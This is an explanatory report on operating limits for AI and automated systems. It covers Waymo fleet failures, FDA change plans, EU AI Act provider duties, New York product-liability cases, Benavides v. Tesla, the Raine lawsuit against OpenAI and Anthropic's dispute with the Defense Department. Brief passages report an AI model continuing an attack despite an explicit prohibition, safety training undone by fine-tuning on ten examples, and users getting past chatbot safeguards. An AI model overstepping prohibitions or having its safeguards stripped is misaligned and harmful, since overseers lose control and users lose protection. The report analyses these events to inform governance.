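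Fleets have reached other limits since then. Over the Fourth of July in 2026, Waymo cars ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco (Popa, 2026, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*). In November, several got stuck on flooded streets during a storm. Waymo had tracked the storm and reduced its fleet beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). Withdrawing some cars early was the right kind of response, because a car in its depot can't block a junction, but it wasn't enough.

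California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must answer first responders within 30 seconds and direct their cars out of an emergency zone within two minutes of an official message. San Francisco wants emergency plans to grow with the size of the fleet, which makes sense because more cars can get stuck at the same time in a larger fleet.

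### Fallbacks for language-model agents

When a request falls outside the tested scope, a language model's simplest fallback is to decline it. This works well if the person can easily get help elsewhere, but it can be dangerous if the request is urgent. When a patient mentions chest pain, for example, a clinic's chatbot should reply with a fixed message, written in advance by a doctor, that tells the patient how to get emergency care.

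The system can also hand the case to a person, who needs the original messages, the reason for the handover and enough time to act. There must be a rule for what happens if nobody responds, such as sending the fixed message after ten minutes. Otherwise the clinic will have the same queue problem as Waymo. If a common blood-pressure tablet is recalled one morning and 200 patients write about it, all their messages fall outside the tested tasks and go to the same few nurses. Posting a notice on the clinic's website would probably help more than adding another nurse.

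For agents that use tools, a third fallback is to reduce permissions. An agent that can change records might be limited to reading them, and one that sends e-mails might be limited to drafting them. Ordinary software outside the model should withdraw the access, because instructing the model not to use it is a weaker safeguard. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes continued an attack despite an explicit prohibition.

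The timing matters as much as it does for the drone. An agent might move a patient's appointment by cancelling the old one and then booking a new one. If it loses its permissions between the two steps, the patient has no appointment. The operator could have the agent book the new appointment before cancelling the old one, or have the software complete or undo both steps together. Testers should interrupt the agent at every step of a task and check what it leaves behind.

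### Extending a limit in steps

When people keep reaching a limit, the operator may want to move it. Test pilots have a well-developed method for this, called envelope expansion. One danger they look for is flutter, a vibration that can grow until it destroys a wing. At each new speed, the crew shakes the aircraft slightly and measures how quickly the vibration dies away. Engineers compare the result with their prediction before they allow the next speed.

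In an invented example, an aircraft's damping is 6 percent at 300 knots, 5 percent at 320 and 4 percent at 340. Extending that trend gives 3 percent at 360 knots and zero at 420. If the crew measures 2 percent at 360, the aircraft is still safe, but the prediction was wrong, so the team stops there and finds out why.

AI developers rarely have a measurement like damping that gives warning before a failure, but near misses can partly substitute for one. Bloomfield and Rushby describe safety performance indicators, which check a lesser claim that supports the critical one. For example, if a car should stay a metre away from pedestrians, repeated violations of that distance reveal a problem before anyone is hurt. The clinic could similarly count the dangerous drafts that its nurses catch.

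In shadow operation, the new version receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. A hospital might run a new sepsis model silently for a month and compare its alarms with what happened to the patients. This tests the model on the real mix of cases at almost no risk. It can't show how people would respond to the outputs, and people's responses were the main problem in the study of medical chatbots and the public.

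Next, the operator releases the new version in stages, giving it to a few users first and expanding after checking the results against limits set in advance. Each stage can reveal only failures that are common enough to appear in it. After 500 conversations with no harm, a release to a million people could still bring thousands of failures.

California's rules for driverless cars combine several of these steps. A maker tests first with a safety driver, then without one, and only then applies to deploy. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the maker of an ordinary car to provide an updated safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and drive 25,000 more test miles throughout the intended domain before changing the conditions of an existing permit. Even with no serious crashes, those miles would support an upper limit of only about one serious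 crash per 8,300 miles, so most of the evidence about rare events has to come from the safety case.

Waymo's expansion in California shows how such reviews can be split between agencies. When Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of the state, San Diego's transit agency objected that stalled cars could block its buses and trolleys, and cited the power cut. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that staff asked Waymo for more information on rider safety during disruptions, then approved the plan in August. Staff treated the objection as outside their remit because a different agency decides whether the cars can operate safely on public roads.

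### Agreeing on changes in advance

AI models can change much more often than cars or drugs, and a full review of every update would be slow. For medical devices that contain AI, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this problem with predetermined change control plans. Congress gave the agency explicit authority for these plans in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI devices in December 2024.

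The maker submits the plan with the device. The plan describes the specific changes the maker expects to make and how it will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It also fixes pass marks beforehand, and the maker does not release a version that misses its pass mark. The plan assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, including how they might affect each other. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

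For example, a company might plan to retrain a chest X-ray model for a new type of scanner, and promise that the model will find at least 90 percent of the collapsed lungs in 500 new images. Choosing the pass mark before seeing the results removes the temptation to lower it afterwards. But a plan covers only changes the maker foresaw and could describe precisely. Replacing a system's underlying language model with a new generation would be hard to cover in such a plan, because nobody can list in advance everything that will behave differently.

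Operators outside medicine can copy the idea by deciding now which changes will require which tests:

| Change | What to test again |
|---|---|
| New model version, or retraining | The full set of tests, including safeguards |
| New instructions or reference documents | Every task they could affect |
| New tool, permission or degree of autonomy | Harmful actions, and interruption at every step |
| A safeguard removed, replaced or reset | The system without it, then with its replacement |
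| New task, user group or language | Representative cases from the new group |
| More requests, or fewer reviewers | Reviewers' accuracy and speed at the new load |
| More units that could fail together | The fallback, with many units calling on it at once |
| A drift alarm, near miss or injury | The conditions that produced it |

Combined changes need a combined test. A new model with new tools may behave differently from either change alone.

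### An invented example: adding Polish

The clinic now wants its assistant to accept messages in Polish and draft replies in Polish. About 30 such messages arrive each day, and two Polish-speaking nurses answer them without the assistant. All the figures here are invented.

Before testing, the doctors decide that the rate of dangerous errors in the drafts must be below 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. The rule of three suggests about 300 tests without a failure. But even a good assistant, with a true rate of 0.2 percent, would pass that test only 55 percent of the time. The clinic therefore compares three designs:

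| Messages tested | Failures allowed | Chance that a good assistant passes |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 55 percent |
| 473 | 1 | 76 percent |
| 628 | 2 | 87 percent |

All three designs give an assistant with a 1 percent error rate at most a 5 percent chance of passing. The clinic chooses the middle design and writes down a rule that it will stop the test and reject the assistant at the second dangerous error, and otherwise continue to message 473. If the true rate is 5 percent, the second error will come after about 40 messages on average, so the clinic can usually skip most of the test.

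The clinic can't start with the 299-message test and switch to the 473-message test if one error appears. That would give an assistant with a 1 percent error rate two ways to pass and raise its chance of passing from 5 to about 7.5 percent. The clinic also can't repeat a failed test until the assistant passes, because three attempts would raise that chance from 5 to about 14 percent.

For about 16 days, the nurses run the assistant in shadow on incoming messages and grade its drafts after writing their own replies. They use real messages because a translation of the English test set would miss the ways Polish speakers describe symptoms. They also test the urgent-symptom filter separately on 100 urgent messages in Polish. If the filter catches all 100, its miss rate is probably below 3 percent, but the nurses still read every message.

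Adding Polish also changes the assistant's instructions, which apply to every conversation, so the clinic repeats some of its English and Spanish tests. This step is easy to forget because nobody asked for a change in those languages.

Suppose the assistant makes one dangerous error in 473 drafts and passes everything else. The clinic starts with ten Polish drafts a day, each reviewed by a nurse who speaks Polish. It will pause the Polish drafts if a dangerous error reaches a patient, if the filter misses an urgent message, or if the nurses find two dangerous drafts among the first 200. An assistant with a true dangerous-error rate of 0.2 percent would trigger the last rule by chance about 6 percent of the time, and one with a rate of 2 percent would trigger it 91 percent of the time. When neither Polish-speaking nurse is on duty, Polish messages go to a telephone interpreter, as they did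 before.

### The comparison with off-label prescribing

Doctors often prescribe drugs off-label, for a condition, dose or age group that the regulator hasn't approved. Radley, Finkelstein and Stafford estimated in 2006 that 21 percent of the use of common drugs was off-label. Off-label prescribing is generally lawful in the United States, and it can be the best treatment available, especially for children and people with rare diseases, whom drug trials often leave out. An AI operator might reasonably ask for the same freedom to use a system beyond its tested scope.

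The same study found that 73 percent of that off-label use had little or no scientific support. In 2016 Eguale and colleagues followed over 46,000 patients in Quebec and found harmful drug reactions 44 percent more often in off-label use than in approved use. The rate for off-label use backed by strong evidence was close to the rate for approved use, while the rate for off-label use without such evidence was 54 percent higher than for approved use. Patients weren't randomly assigned, so differences between them may explain part of the gap, but the pattern suggests that safety depends more on the evidence for a use than on whether the label includes it.

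Off-label prescribing also starts from a drug that has passed safety trials in people, and the drug's composition stays the same. A licensed doctor chooses it for a particular patient and can stop it if the patient reacts badly. Pharmacists can question the prescription, regulators collect reports of harm, and US law restricts how companies may promote unapproved uses. This oversight can still fail. In the 1990s many American doctors prescribed fenfluramine and phentermine together for weight loss, although the FDA had approved the drugs only separately. Fenfluramine left the market in 1997 after doctors linked it to damaged heart valves.

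AI deployments have only part of this system. A doctor who asks a language model about one unusual case and checks the answer against other sources is in a fairly similar position to one who prescribes off-label. But most operators don't need a licence, the model may change with the next update, and general-purpose AI has no reporting system as established as the one for drugs. A new instruction to the clinic's assistant also affects every patient who writes in, while an off-label prescription affects only one.

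An operator could justify some of the freedom that doctors have in off-label prescribing by fixing the model version, having a qualified person judge each untested case, and recording the results. Under these conditions, a Polish-speaking nurse at the clinic could responsibly try the assistant on a single message before the trial finishes. The proposal to let the assistant answer patients overnight by itself would leave out the qualified judgement that makes off-label prescribing defensible.

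## Dividing responsibility between developer and operator

If a dangerous draft from the hypothetical clinic's AI assistant reaches a patient, both the clinic and the developer of the assistant's language model may have had a chance to prevent it. Each party's share of responsibility should depend largely on what it could have known and controlled.

The developer knows how it trained the model, what its tests covered and where the model failed. It also hears about problems from many customers and can build a limit into the model for all of them. The operator knows what the system is for, who uses it and what happens to the output. The operator also chooses the instructions, tools and reviewers, and can switch the system off.

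The developer should state the limits its evidence supports, warn of failures that operators couldn't easily discover, and design against misuse it can foresee. The operator should stay within those limits, monitor the system in use and report what goes wrong. The developer then has to pass important reports on to its other customers, because nobody else knows who they all are.

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for placing the cost of an accident on whoever could avoid it most cheaply. Suppose that 200 hospitals use a model that often misreads children's doses. The developer could spend €50,000 once to block requests about children. If each hospital instead spent €2,000 on training its staff, the total would be €400,000, and some staff would forget the training. But if a nurse at one hospital has stopped reading the model's drafts before approving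 them, the hospital can find out from its approval log, and the developer usually can't.

### How the EU AI Act divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns most of these duties for high-risk systems, which include systems for certain uses in employment, education and emergency patient triage, and AI safety components in products such as medical devices. A firm that builds a triage tool on another company's language model is the tool's provider, even though it didn't train the model.

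Responsibility depends largely on the system's intended purpose, which the Act defines as the use the provider intends, including its context and conditions. Courts and regulators can look for this purpose in the instructions, the technical documentation and the provider's advertising. If a provider's manual limits the system to office work but the provider advertises it for hospital wards, the provider may therefore be responsible for its use on those wards.

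Article 9 of the Act also requires providers to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as those of normal use. Such misuse is use outside the intended purpose that could result from predictable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Providers must first reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible, so they can't rely on a warning in the manual instead of making a feasible design change. They must then add protective measures for the remaining risks and give operators the information and, where appropriate, training they need.

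Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the instructions for use must cover the intended purpose, the accuracy the provider tested, known circumstances that could create risks, and the human oversight the system needs. Such instructions come close to a written operating envelope. Article 26 requires operators to follow them, assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months. If an operator has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authorities.

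### When an operator takes on the provider's duties

An operator can become the provider of a high-risk system in three ways, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which gives the text as amended in July 2026. The operator can put its own name on the system, make a substantial modification to it, or change the purpose of another AI system so that it becomes high-risk. An employer might do the last by setting up a general chatbot to rank job applicants.

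A substantial modification is a change that the provider didn't plan for in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its purpose. Removing a filter that the assessment relied on could well qualify. An update that the provider assessed in advance would not. The FDA takes a similar approach to planned changes in medical devices. Many cases will be borderline because AI systems change so often. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on modifications and on responsibilities along the supply chain.

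Once an operator becomes the provider of a system, the original provider no longer counts as its provider but must still cooperate. Under the July amendments, it must supply enough technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing, where these are relevant to meeting the Act's requirements.

That duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. The exception is understandable, since the developer of a general chatbot can't prepare documents for every use its customers invent. But one sentence in the terms can leave an operator without the failure data when it needs them most. An operator considering such a change should first check the terms for that sentence and, if it is there, either negotiate for the data or choose another supplier.

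Article 25 also doesn't cover some dangerous changes of use, because its test is the legal category of the new use, not how far that use is from anything the developer tested. FINOS's *Model Overreach / Expanded Use*, part of an AI governance framework for financial firms, describes a firm that introduces a language model to help with client communications and later uses it to generate investment advice. The firm may have no evidence that the advice is sound, but investment advice isn't on the Act's high-risk list, so this change alone wouldn't make the firm a provider of a high-risk system. Financial regulations would still apply.

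The high-risk duties don't apply yet. The amending regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and postponed them from August 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

| Type of high-risk system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in listed fields, such as employment and education | 2 December 2027 |
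| AI in products under EU safety legislation, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

The Act also generally exempts systems that were on the market before the relevant date from its high-risk rules, unless their design changes significantly afterwards.

### Modified general-purpose models

Separate rules cover the general-purpose model underneath a system, and its provider's duties have applied since August 2025. According to CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, an operator that trains such a model further can become the provider of a new one, but only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of very large-scale harm).

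The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 turn this into a rough numerical test, which Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) also describes. The modifier becomes a provider if

computing power used for the modification > ⅓ × computing power used to train the original model

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the guidelines use a third of the Act's thresholds instead. That is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A modifier that becomes a provider has to document only its modification.

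Suppose a developer used 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model, so the threshold is 10²⁵. A hospital that trains the model further on its own letters might use 10²⁰ operations, which is one hundred-thousandth of the threshold, so it wouldn't become the model's provider.

Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification affects safety. In 2023, Qi and colleagues got GPT-3.5 Turbo to comply with requests it had been trained to refuse by training it further on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The compute threshold is still useful, because a much lower one would burden thousands of small firms with paperwork meant for model developers. An operator that falls below it avoids that paperwork, but still needs to test the modified model and can still become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

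### The new Product Liability Directive

The AI Act mostly sets out what companies must do before anyone gets hurt. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation, and is due to apply to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its rules will therefore take effect almost a year before the AI Act's first duties for high-risk systems.

The directive replaces rules from 1985 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person has to show a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court deciding this must consider reasonably foreseeable use as well as the instructions. It will presume a defect if the claimant shows that the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements meant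 to prevent that kind of harm, or if the company fails to obey a court order to disclose relevant evidence.

Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service takes on a manufacturer's liability. The original manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by its own updates, even long after the sale. Neither can exclude or limit its liability to the injured person by contract.

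The directive covers harm to individuals, such as injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and loss of private property or data. It doesn't cover a company's lost profits, and it leaves an operator's careless use of an unmodified system to national law.

### Missing guards in New York

American courts have dealt with altered safeguards for decades, and two New York cases about teenagers at work show how the responsibility can divide.

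Gerald Robinson was 17 and had worked at Plastic Jewel Parts for about three weeks when a moulding machine caught his hand in 1971. The machine's maker, Reed-Prentice, had fitted a gate that kept hands away from the moulds, and the machine ran only when the gate was closed. Plastic Jewel wanted to mould beads onto a continuous nylon cord, so it cut a hole of about 6 by 14 inches in the gate's window, which made it possible to reach inside while the gate was closed and the machine was running.

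Reed-Prentice knew about this. Before the sale, its representatives had seen two identical machines with holes in their gates, and Plastic Jewel's plant manager had asked for a gate that would suit the work. Reed-Prentice refused to change its design and complained in a letter that its customer had "completely flaunted the safeties". At the trial, an expert described two changes to the gate that would have allowed the bead work without making the machine unreasonably dangerous. The jury assigned 40 percent of the liability to Reed-Prentice.

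In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice Division of Package Machinery Co* (1980), the New York Court of Appeals reversed that verdict. The court held that a manufacturer isn't liable if someone substantially modifies a product after it leaves the manufacturer's control and the modification causes the injury. This applied even though Reed-Prentice could foresee the modification, because a manufacturer doesn't have to design a machine whose safety features nobody can bypass.

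Luis Liriano was 17 and a week into his job when a meat grinder caught his hand in 1993. Hobart had sold the grinder with a safety guard, but someone removed it while Liriano's employer owned the machine. The grinder carried no warning against using it without the guard.

In *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1998), the New York Court of Appeals held that a claim for failure to warn can survive even where the rule from Robinson's case bars a claim for defective design. The reasons for not making manufacturers design against later alterations are weaker, or absent, when they only have to warn.

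The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit then upheld the verdict against Hobart in *Liriano v. Hobart Corp* (1999). Hobart had argued that everyone knows meat grinders are dangerous, but the court answered that a warning can also tell people about a safer alternative. A "steep grade" sign adds little if drivers can see the hill, but a sign pointing to a flatter road may change their route. Similarly, a worker may know that a grinder can injure him but not that a guard exists and that he can ask for one.

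The jury assigned 5 percent of the companies' liability to Hobart and 95 percent to the employer. A second trial put a third of the overall fault on Liriano himself, which left Hobart with about 3 percent of the total.

For AI, Robinson's case favours a developer whose customer secretly removes a working filter. Liriano's case suggests that the developer should still warn the system's users if it knows that customers do this. If a hospital removed a medication filter, for example, the warning could read, "The medication filter is off. A filtered version is available." It should appear on the nurse's screen, because the nurse may never see the contract in which the hospital agreed to remove the filter.

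A developer can rely on Robinson's case only within limits. New York makes an exception for products that the manufacturer deliberately built to work without a safety feature, and a developer that lets customers switch off its filter may fall within that exception. The court also assessed the manufacturer's duty as of the moment the product left its control. A language model that runs on the developer's own computers stays under the developer's control, so the developer can often see how customers use it and can change it at any time.

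A later New York case concerned a safeguard that had worn out. A farmer's post-hole digger came with a plastic shield over its rotating parts. The shield, which would have cost $40 to replace, broke after repeated contact with the ground, and the farmer took it off for good after about four years. In 2004 the machine caught the jacket of a 16-year-old girl and severed her arm.

The majority opinion in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc* (Abdus-Salaam, 2014) let stand a jury verdict that put 30 percent of the fault on a farmer and 67 percent on three companies that made, distributed or sold a digger. One of the digger's engineers knew that its shield sometimes touched the ground in field trials, but nobody had tested how much contact it could take. The shield's maker had hit a frozen shield with a weight and pushed one from the side, each only once. Removing the shield after it broke didn't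 automatically excuse the companies if it was badly designed.

One judge dissented, pointing out that the farmer had ignored large warnings and that an intact shield would have prevented the accident. That is a fair criticism of how the jury divided the blame. But the majority's rule gives manufacturers a good reason to test safeguards under the conditions in which they will be used. A chatbot developer that tested its safeguards only in short conversations, despite knowing that many users have long ones, would be in a similar position to the digger's maker.

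### Autopilot on roads it wasn't designed for

Nobody removed a safeguard in *Benavides v. Tesla*. The plaintiffs argued that Tesla had never built the one that mattered.

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the company's Autopilot driver assistance switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and injuring Dillon Angulo.

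The plaintiffs' experts said Tesla had designed Autopilot only for limited-access divided highways, but drivers could activate it on any road with lane markings, according to Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*. They also criticised the car's driver monitoring and its failure to warn or brake. The judge decided that a reasonable jury could find the lack of a road restriction to be a design defect. Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* connects this ruling to the operational design domain (ODD) and notes that the issue has come up in fatal Autopilot crashes since 2016.

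At the trial, the engineering professor Missy Cummings testified that other carmakers were already using geofencing, which blocks a system on roads it wasn't designed for. Tesla relied on warnings instead. Cummings said that drivers ignored the warnings in the car and that the owner's manual was hard to access, according to Transport Topics' *Tesla Failed to Stop Autopilot Misuse, Safety Expert Says*. Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame, partly because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

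In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports compensatory damages of $42.6 million and punitive damages of $200 million. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict.

Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, where the case was pending in July 2026. That month, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce filed a brief, listed in its *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026), arguing that the verdict would create a duty to adopt features that aren't standard in the industry. According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, Florida, Alabama and Georgia also want the court to throw out the judgment or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. On the figures above, that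 would reduce the punitive damages to about $128 million.

The Chamber has a point that juries set engineering standards inconsistently, since one jury may demand a geofence and the next may not. But Tesla wrote the restriction itself, and its cars could already detect their location. A developer can much more easily defend not enforcing a limit if enforcement would have required technology that nobody had.

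The verdict also offers little guidance on customers who injure themselves. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders who had never used Autopilot or agreed to anything. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) explains that, with the same division of fault, a driver who sued Tesla would have received nothing in most states, because the driver was more to blame than the company.

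### OpenAI's terms of use

OpenAI has argued that a user's breach of its terms helps to excuse the company. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old, took his own life in 2025 after discussing suicide with ChatGPT for months. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. The *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint* includes claims for defective design, failure to warn and wrongful death.

In its response that November, OpenAI attributed the harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use of ChatGPT". It pointed to terms that bar teenagers from using the service without a parent's consent, as Lawler reported in *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. It also argued that Adam had broken its terms by bypassing its safety measures. According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide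 that ChatGPT helped plan*, the company said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times over about nine months.

According to Stocktwits' *OpenAI Pushes Back In Teen Suicide Lawsuit*, OpenAI separately argued that ChatGPT hadn't caused Adam's death. It said his full chat history showed this, and that he had described suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used the chatbot. The company also cited a clause in its terms that limits its liability.

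The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming everyone else, including Adam, and that Adam had used ChatGPT as the company had programmed it to work.

The causation argument depends on evidence a court can examine. The argument from the terms is weaker, because teenagers predictably use popular websites without asking their parents, and such use is hard to call unforeseeable. Both sides can cite the 100 referrals, which show that a safeguard often worked and that the conversations continued anyway. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, so a technical control was feasible, though nobody can know whether it would have saved Adam.

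New York's decisions don't bind the California court where the Raines sued, and courts in some other states give more weight to whether a company could foresee the misuse. The comparison still helps identify the factual dispute. If Adam deliberately defeated a safeguard that otherwise worked, OpenAI's position is closer to Reed-Prentice's. If the safeguard weakened during ordinary long conversations, a problem OpenAI acknowledged that August, its position is closer to that of the digger's maker.

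As of 1 December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated lawsuits making such claims in San Francisco, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The same day, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

### When a disclaimer fails

A written limit is easy to add, and it can cover things that software can't detect, such as whether an insurer will use a summary to refuse a claim. But it works only if people read it, remember it and choose to follow it, whereas an enforced limit such as a geofence works even when a driver is distracted.

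Enforced limits also have drawbacks. For example, a map error could disable a driving system on a permitted highway. Developers should therefore enforce the limits that software can check reliably and put the others in writing, with an operator who checks that people follow them. Software can usually enforce limits on location, tools, conversation length and number of requests, while limits on what the system is used for usually belong in writing.

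A disclaimer works best between two companies that both understand it. A developer and a hospital can agree on who will pay for certain losses, and the hospital can ask for a lower price or more test data in return for taking on more risk. But an injured patient took no part in that agreement, and neither did the two people standing by the road in Key Largo.

A disclaimer is also weak if the company's own conduct contradicts it. Critics have long argued that the name "Autopilot" misleads drivers about what the system can do. A developer similarly weakens its disclaimer if it bans medical use in its terms but publishes success stories about doctors who use the product, or if its usage data show thousands of forbidden requests a day and it keeps accepting them.

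Sometimes the law overrides written terms. Under the new EU directive, a liability cap can't reduce what a manufacturer owes an injured person. Under the AI Act, a written exclusion of high-risk uses releases the original provider only from helping the new provider, not from liability for a defect that was already in the product.

Terms of use are still useful because honest operators can learn from them where the tested scope ends. An operator that knowingly exceeds a clear limit should carry much more of the blame. If developers were liable for harm no matter what their customers did, they would have good reason to withdraw useful products or monitor everyone closely. A clear, prominent limit stated alongside a safer alternative is good evidence that the developer met its responsibility, provided it also took the feasible technical steps.

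### An invented deployment that drifted

Suppose a European hospital buys an AI assistant to summarise the notes that ambulance crews send ahead. The developer tested it with staff who also read the original notes. After six months, staff on busy nights begin asking it to rank waiting patients by urgency, and they treat them in that order. One night it ranks a woman with unusual heart attack symptoms last, and the delay causes her long-term harm.

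Emergency patient triage is on the AI Act's high-risk list. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, the hospital could become the provider of such a system by changing the assistant's purpose, although it isn't clear that an informal habit among night staff would count as a change of purpose. If staff got round the assistant's refusal to rank patients, the hospital should bear most of the blame. The developer's share should be much larger if it had seen ranking requests from dozens of hospitals and done nothing.

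| Duty | Developer | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| State the limits | Describe the tested use, and list ranking as untested | Turn this into a rule that night staff will see |
| Warn | Explain that summaries may omit unusual symptoms, and recommend a proper triage method | Pass the warning to everyone on the shift, including temporary staff |
| Design against foreseeable misuse | Block requests to rank patients, since crowded departments will predictably make them | Keep enough triage nurses on duty that staff don't need a shortcut |
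| Stay within the limits | Don't advertise the assistant for triage | Stop the ranking until someone has tested it |
| Monitor | Look for ranking requests in the usage data it may lawfully see | Sample the requests each week, and ask staff how they use the answers |
| Report | Tell other hospitals about the failure | Tell the developer about the injury at once, and notify the authorities where the law requires it |
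| If the hospital wants to continue ranking | Supply failure data and test access, unless it has excluded high-risk uses in writing | Complete the provider's assessments before patients depend on the result |

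## The dispute over limits on military use of Claude

In 2026, Anthropic and the US Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, went to court over limits on uses of Claude that had not yet begun, whereas developers and operators usually litigate a limit after an accident. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Department insisted on a contract that allowed all lawful uses. When Anthropic refused, the Department designated the company a risk to its supply chain. Two courts have since reached opposite conclusions about whether it could do so.

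### How the dispute developed

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes Claude Gov, the version the Department began using in March 2025. Its monitor gives each prompt a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't see the scores. Claude Gov's usage policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example. It banned autonomous warfare and mass surveillance, but Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing those bans and couldn't directly see how the military used the model.

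The Department accepted these terms at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it asked Anthropic to replace every restriction with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of the restrictions but kept the two bans.

The court's order and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* record what happened next:

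| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 January | Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, orders "any lawful use" language in all its AI contracts |
| 24 February | Hegseth gives Anthropic three days to agree. He threatens to designate it a supply chain risk, or to force it to supply Claude under the Defense Production Act |
| 26 February | Anthropic refuses |
| 27 February | President Trump orders all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announces the designation and forbids military contractors to do any business with the company |
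| 4 March | Anthropic receives formal notice of designations under two different statutes |
| 9 March | Anthropic files cases in San Francisco and Washington |
| 26 March | The San Francisco court suspends the measures before it |
| 8 April | The Washington court declines to suspend the other designation |
| 27 August | The San Francisco court rules for Anthropic |
| 25 September | The Washington court rules for the Department |
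| 13 October | Anthropic asks for a rehearing |

OpenAI made its own deal with the Department within hours of the talks collapsing, as Nolan reported in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026). According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), OpenAI accepted "any lawful use".

### Two limits with different reasons

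Anthropic defended its two limits together, but they rest on different kinds of argument. Its chief executive set out both on the day of the refusal, in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that today's most advanced AI systems "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He accepted that such weapons may one day be critical to national defence, and said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department on making the systems more reliable but that the Department hadn't taken up the offer.

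Amodei's statement is a claim about an operating envelope. It concerns what current models can do, so better models and better evidence could move the limit. It doesn't depend on the view, held by some people, that no machine should be allowed to decide to kill, however well it performs.

The objection to mass surveillance is mostly about rights. Amodei pointed out that the US government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that AI could combine them into a comprehensive picture of anyone's life. A more accurate model would make this problem worse. Anthropic also raised one concern about reliability. The San Francisco court quotes its statement that Claude might be "collecting more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Testers could measure how often that happens, but a good result would not resolve the objection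 about rights.

Even on weapons, Anthropic gave the public its judgement without measurements to support it. Amodei's statement gives no failure rate and doesn't distinguish between kinds of autonomous weapons. In a January email to the Department, he wrote that Anthropic's proposals came from its understanding of the models' "capabilities, edge cases, and failure modes". The court says that Anthropic based its view on Claude's training and testing, but reports no results. The lack of results is a reason for caution, but it isn't evidence that Claude would fail at every task the ban covers.

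### Support from employees of rival companies

Employees of OpenAI and Google, signing as individuals, filed a brief supporting Anthropic's position. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* reports 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist.

Newswav's *OpenAI and Google workers back Anthropic in legal battle with US government* quotes the workers' technical claim that the best current AI systems "cannot safely or reliably handle fully autonomous lethal targeting". The workers also argued that while no law covers these uses, the limits developers put in their contracts and software are "a vital safeguard", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*.

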